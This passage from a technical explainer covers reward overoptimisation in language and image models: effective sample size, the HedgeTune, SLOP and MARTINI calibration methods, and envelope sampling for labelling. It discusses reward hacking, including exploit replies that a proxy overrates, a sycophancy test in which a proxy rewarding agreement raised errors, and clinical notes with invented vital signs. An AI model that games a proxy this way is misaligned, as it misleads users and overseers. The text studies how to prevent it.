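As λ grows, a few high-scoring replies take most of the weight. Sargood and colleagues track this with the effective sample size,

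ESS = 1 / Σ w_i²,

which is N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single reply has all the weight. The forecast is roughly as accurate as a plain average over ESS replies from the tilted policy itself.

For standard normal scores and large N, the effective sample size is about N·e^(−λ²). With 8,192 replies, it is about 3,000 at λ = 1, 150 at λ = 2 and 1 at λ = 3, where the KL divergence is 4.5 nats.

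Other score distributions can give a much smaller effective sample size. Sargood and colleagues drew 8,192 images for each of 19 pairs of an image class and a text prompt. They scaled the true rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and reweighted the images by them with λ = 1. The effective sample size was 4,043 for a fire engine on a busy street and 1 for a golden retriever running on a beach. Their image model receives only the class, so a retriever on a beach is probably a rare image with an extreme reward.

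There is also a hard limit. The KL divergence of the weights from equal weighting is

Σ w_i log(N·w_i) = log N − H(w),

where H(w) is the entropy of the weights, which is never negative. N samples therefore can't represent a policy more than log N nats from the base policy, which is why Aouad and colleagues' pools of 8,192 replies stop at about 9 nats. A usable forecast stops well short of that limit. Since H(w) is at least log ESS, the divergence is at most log(N/ESS), so a developer who insists on an effective sample size of 100 can get no further than 4.4 nats with 8,192 replies.

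The effective sample size can be misleading because it depends on which scores were sampled. In the normal example at λ = 3, an actual sample of 8,192 would typically give an effective sample size of a few dozen instead of 1, because it lacks the scores near 6 that dominate the variance. Rare exploits make the problem worse. In the example with ordinary replies, good replies and exploits, a sample of 1,000 usually contains no exploits, so its forecast misses the collapse in true reward at λ = 7, even though the effective sample size of about 100 seems adequate.

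Labels are usually much harder to get than proxy scores, so a developer can score a very large pool of replies, pick some at random with probabilities w_i, and label only those. The unweighted average of their true rewards estimates Ĝ(λ). The limit of log N then depends on the number of replies scored, which can be far larger than the number labelled.

### Solving for the peak

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that looks for the peak directly. It covers best-of-n, soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, and needs only a set of replies with both scores:

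1. Convert each proxy score to its percentile u among the sampled replies.
2. Write down the density p_θ(u) that the method gives to each percentile at setting θ, which is n, λ or the Poisson rate.
3. Compute ψ(u, θ), the derivative of log p_θ(u) with respect to θ. For best-of-n it is 1/n + log u.
4. Find the θ at which the average of V·ψ under p_θ is zero, by bisection or Newton's method. For best-of-n, round the answer to a whole number.

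For soft best-of-n, the density has no simple formula, so the algorithm simulates the selection. The average in step 4 is the slope of the estimated gold curve. For exponential tilting, ψ is U − E_λ[U], and the condition becomes zero covariance between true and proxy reward, which marks a peak. A developer could solve this condition with the weights w_i, without converting anything to percentiles.

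The method needs true rewards for a one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or from a reward model too expensive to use all the time, so the peak the method finds is the peak of that judge's or model's scores.

HedgeTune recovered the peak for all three methods in the synthetic test. The gain of about 10% reported in that test is for tuned soft best-of-n over ordinary best-of-n at the same n. A developer who could lower n would have gained less from the tuning. For the trained proxies on AlpacaFarm, the researchers suggest using ordinary hyperparameter search to find a good setting.

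#### When the curve has several peaks

Khalaf and colleagues justify the root-finding with their theorem that the gold curve has at most one turning point, but the theorem is false in general. A point with zero slope may be a peak or a valley. The gold curve in the earlier four-score example has a peak near λ = 3 and a valley near λ = 6. Bisection between λ = 4, where the slope is negative, and λ = 10, where it is positive, converges to the valley. Bisection can't start between λ = 0 and λ = 12 because the slope is positive at both ends.

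The remedy requires no new labels, because the ones used to estimate the slope can also be used to compute Ĝ(λ) at every λ. A developer can therefore compute the whole curve on a grid and choose the highest point that the effective sample size supports.

A more serious failure occurs when the sample lacks the replies that cause true reward to fall. In the sample without exploits, true reward and proxy reward are positively correlated at every λ, so the equation has no root and stronger optimisation always appears better.

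#### Tuning several weights at once

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues extend this calibration to several scores. Their policy, a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", multiplies powers of several models' probabilities by exponentials of several rewards. They draw replies from the base policy for a set of calibration prompts and label them. They then reweight the replies as above to estimate the true reward, and adjust the weights on the models and rewards by gradient ascent on that estimate. They describe HedgeTune as essentially the case where the base policy keeps a weight of 1 and the proxy's weight can't be negative.

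Allowing negative weights helps when a proxy is reliably wrong. Wang and colleagues paired a vision-language model, which answered 63.4% of multiple-choice science questions correctly when sampled, with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could set. They used 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for testing. When the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the best weight was negative, and accuracy rose above the vision-language model's own. In terms of the gold curve, the base covariance was negative and the calibration moved λ below zero.

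On grade-school mathematics problems, they pooled the likelihoods that four small language models assigned to each answer, again using 200 problems for calibration. With Gemma-3-1B generating the answers, picking the one with the highest pooled score raised average accuracy from 43.7% to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the best simple best-of-n baseline. With the strongest generator, Phi-3.5-mini, pooling reached 84.3%, slightly below that baseline's 84.5%.

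These are favourable conditions for calibration. The science questions had at most five possible answers, so no important answer was too rare to label.

### Tilting by the regression

Tuning λ leaves the proxy's errors in place and stops before they do too much damage. The alternative is to correct the proxy. Suppose a developer knows m and uses W = m(U) as the new proxy. Replies with the same U have the same W, and the average true reward of replies with W = w is w, because W already is the average true reward at each score. The regression of true reward on the new proxy is therefore the identity function, and the covariance formula gives

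G′(λ) = Cov_λ(V, W) = Var_λ(m(U)) ≥ 0,

with averages now taken under the policy tilted by m(U). The gold curve never falls, and it rises at every λ unless m is constant. Expected true reward also equals the expected score of the new proxy at every λ, so the score that the developer watches is an honest forecast.

In the example with exploits, the new scores are 0 for ordinary replies, 1 for good ones and −1 for exploits. With these scores, expected true reward at λ = 7 is 0.99.

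No other use of the same proxy does better. If a policy reweights replies by their proxy score alone, its expected true reward equals its expected m(U), so

E_π[V] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[m(U)] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

The right-hand side is the original objective with the regression m(U) as the reward, and tilting by m(U) maximises it. This tilt therefore gives the highest expected true reward achievable at each KL divergence using the proxy score alone.

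### Is the conditional mean the best target?

Sargood and colleagues base their method, MARTINI, on this idea and use several proxies at once. The regression becomes E₀[V | R], where R is the list of proxy scores. They aim instead to match π*, the policy that tilting by true reward would produce. The mismatch is KL(π*‖π_g), where π_g is the policy tilted by a function g of the proxies.

This divergence splits into two parts. One compares how often the two policies produce each combination of proxy scores. The other compares them among replies with identical scores, where π_g always keeps the base policy's proportions, so no choice of g affects it. The best g makes the first part zero, which requires

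g(r) = (1/λ)·log E₀[e^(λV) | R = r].

For small λ, this is the conditional mean plus (λ/2)·Var₀(V | R = r). Two tilts whose scores differ by δ have a KL divergence of about ½λ²·Var₀(δ), so using the conditional mean instead costs only

(λ⁴/8)·Var₀( Var₀(V | R) ),

to leading order. By comparison, the part that no function of the proxies can remove is about ½λ² times the average conditional variance. At λ = 0.1, with both variances equal to 1, the extra cost is about 0.00001 nats and the unavoidable part about 0.005. A developer who fits the conditional mean by ordinary least squares therefore loses almost nothing when λ is small.

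At larger λ the two targets can differ greatly, and the exact formula is then the wrong one for raising true reward. Suppose two proxy scores are equally common. Every reply at the first has a true reward of 1, while half the replies at the second have 3 and half have −3. With λ = 2, the formula assigns them scores of 1 and 2.65, because π* would concentrate on the replies with a reward of 3. But tilting by proxy score alone also upweights the replies with −3 by the same factor. Tilting by the formula therefore lowers expected true reward from 0.5 to 0.04, while tilting by the conditional means, 1 and 0, raises it to 0.88.

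### Language and image experiments

Sargood and colleagues fit the combination from a small labelled set, by least squares on true rewards or from rankings of several samples. The fit from rankings estimates a slightly different quantity, which may not equal the conditional mean. They tried weights based on correlations, a linear formula and a small neural network, and chose among them by held-out error. The fitted score then guides an existing steering method, which needs no further true rewards.

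In the language experiment, the base model wrote 128-token passages without a prompt. True reward was low perplexity under a larger language model, meaning that the larger model assigned the text's tokens high probability. The four proxies were two BERT models' scores, a grammatical acceptability score, and a measure of word variety. The researchers used either 256 labelled passages or 256 rankings of eight passages each.

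The image experiment used four published models of image quality and text alignment as proxies, and a 7-billion-parameter vision-language reward model as the true reward. Each class–prompt pair had its own fit, based on 32 labelled images or 128 rankings.

The table shows how far average true reward was from the average under the ideal policy, which is tilted by true reward, at λ = 1 on the standardised scale. Lower is better. The language results are for one steering strength, 0.03.

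| What guided the model | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 20.3 | 7.5 |
| Best single proxy, chosen from labelled values | 25.6 | 2.6 |
| All four proxies, equally weighted | 20.2 | 2.7 |
| Combination fitted to true rewards | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Combination fitted to rankings | 17.2 | 1.7 |

In the language experiment, steering with the best single proxy made the text worse. The gap widened as steering got stronger, reaching 35.2 at a strength of 0.125, while both fitted combinations continued to narrow it. They closed only part of the gap, and the rest could come from errors in the steering as well as in the fitted score.

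The image results should be read with more caution. The averages cover only the seven pairs with effective sample sizes above 1,000. Over all 19 pairs, the combination fitted to true rewards ranked fourth of six methods on the average gap and second on the median, although the target is poorly estimated for many of the added pairs. The researchers also chose each pair's steering strength by comparing the results with the ideal policy, which required true rewards for thousands of images. They leave open how to choose the strength without such a reference.

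A better fit didn't always produce better images either. Raising the number of labels from 32 to 256 improved the correlation with true reward from 0.56 to 0.63, but the average gap grew from 1.3 to 2.7 because several pairs overshot the target. The per-prompt condition also calls for a separate fit for every prompt, which would be impractical for a chatbot that receives millions of different prompts.

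### When the important replies are rare

The proof that tilting by m(U) never lowers true reward assumes that the developer knows m. A fitted version m̂ is another proxy. Tilting by it gives the gold curve a slope of Cov_λ(m(U), m̂(U)), so true reward falls wherever this covariance is negative. Least squares on base samples estimates m accurately at scores that are common under the base policy, but tilting moves the policy away from those scores.

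In the earlier sample of 1,000 replies without exploits, every label fits the line m̂(u) = u, which is the original proxy, so the repair changes nothing and true reward still collapses. If the developer instead assumes that m̂ stays flat above the highest labelled score, exploits get the same score as good replies, as they did under the ceiling at 1, and true reward never falls. The labels are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the developer's guess about scores that have no labels.

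In this example, using proxy scores to choose which replies to label keeps the number of labels small, though many replies must still be scored. A sample of about 30,000 base replies would include at least one exploit 95% of the time, and the exploit's unusual score of 2 would single it out for labelling.

A developer can also take labels from a partly optimised policy. If the policy has tilt strength κ, then

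G(λ) = E_κ[V·e^((λ−κ)U)] / E_κ[e^((λ−κ)U)],

and the log N limit now applies to the distance from that policy instead of from the base. At κ = 4, exploits make up 4.5% of replies, so 200 labels would include about nine of them. The formula holds only if the trained policy is close to a tilted one. Dandapanthula and colleagues add a practical objection to the usual form of this approach, in which developers alternate between collecting labels and retraining. Each round requires new annotations and another training run.

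#### Envelope sampling

Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which replies a developer should label if there will be only one round. Let r be the repaired proxy, and measure a policy by expected true reward minus β times its KL divergence. They prove that the policy tilted by r falls short of the best possible value by at most

(λ/2)·C·Var_ρ(V − r),

where ρ is the distribution from which the labelled replies come. C is the largest factor by which any policy on the path between the tilt by r and the tilt by V makes a reply more likely than ρ does. Labels from the base policy make C large whenever optimisation can multiply the frequency of a rare reply.

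The true reward is unknown, so they consider every reward within a certain distance of the proxy. For each reply they take the highest probability that tilting by any of these rewards would give it, and rescale the results to add up to one. They call this distribution the *envelope* and show that it minimises the worst case of C. If p is a reply's probability under the policy tilted by the current proxy, its envelope probability is proportional to

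p / ( p + (1 − p)·e^(−λσ(p)) ), with σ(p) = min{ M/√(p(1 − p)), S }.

M and S set how far the true reward may be from the proxy, in standard deviation and in range. The envelope starts from the optimised policy because that policy produces the replies that the proxy overrates. It then shifts probability towards replies that are rare under the policy, to cover good replies that the proxy underrates and the policy may have stopped producing.

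To work out how many labels it takes to repair the proxy, the researchers extend their model of rare bad outputs to K different bad outputs, each with base probability ε/K. Labelling an output corrects the proxy on that output only. Unlabelled bad outputs keep their inflated scores, so the developer has to find nearly all the bad outputs.

| Where the labelled outputs come from | Labels needed |
|---|---|
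| Base policy | of order (K/ε)·log K |
| Envelope, when λ is large enough | of order K·log K |
| Any distribution at all | at least of order K·log K |

With K = 100 and ε = 0.01, finding every bad output takes about 52,000 base samples on average. The theorem guarantees a 95% chance of success with about 1,500 envelope samples.

#### The sycophancy test

Dandapanthula and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter language model answer trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer. They allowed only two replies, the correct answer and the user's, so they could compute every tilt exactly. The proxy was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. Tilting at λ = 4 raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

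The error rate was above 33% after 256 labels from the base policy, compared with 2.1% after 256 from the envelope. Labelling all 116 question–answer pairs took more than 14,000 draws from the base policy, compared with about 450 from the envelope, a ratio close to the theory's 1/ε.

The test covers only the problem of finding the bad answers. It doesn't measure whether a repair works on new questions, because each label corrected one answer to one question and the error rate was measured on the same questions. With only two possible answers, a developer could also have labelled all 116 pairs.

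#### The clinical-note test

The second experiment does require the repair to generalise. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a larger model scored them for completeness using a rubric. The rubric rewarded notes for recording vital signs, so the larger model overrated notes that invented them. Scores from GPT-5.6 Terra, used in place of a physician's, served as the true reward. Another model read eight labelled notes and rewrote the rubric, and the researchers then used DPO to train the note-writer against the new rubric. The table gives averages over three seeds after 128 updates.

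| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, with rubric repaired from base notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, with rubric repaired from envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The two trained policies differ in quality by 0.095, with a 95% interval of 0.049 to 0.150. The envelope version gained only 0.007 over no training. The repair prevented the harm but didn't make completeness a good guide to quality.

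The repaired rubrics written from envelope notes gave the lowest score for any invented vital sign, while those written from base notes only capped or reduced the score. Eight labels were enough because the model rewriting the rubric could turn a few examples into a general rule, which a regression on proxy scores can't do.

Most of this benefit probably came from labelling the optimised model's notes, and little from the envelope's reweighting. The researchers sampled the envelope by drawing notes from the optimised model and rejecting some, with a target acceptance rate of 80%. At that rate, no note can be more than 1.25 times as likely under the envelope as under the optimised model. The researchers confirm that labelling the optimised model's samples was sufficient in both experiments. The envelope did better in simulations where the proxy overrated several rare outputs by different amounts.

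Sampling the envelope can also take a lot of computation when the reweighting is strong. In one simulation with five possible outputs, rejection sampling would need about 240,000 draws for each accepted one. Training a model to produce envelope samples avoids the rejections and worked in small simulations, but Dandapanthula and colleagues say no one has yet demonstrated a scalable version for language models. A developer also has to choose M and S, usually without being able to check that the true reward lies within them.
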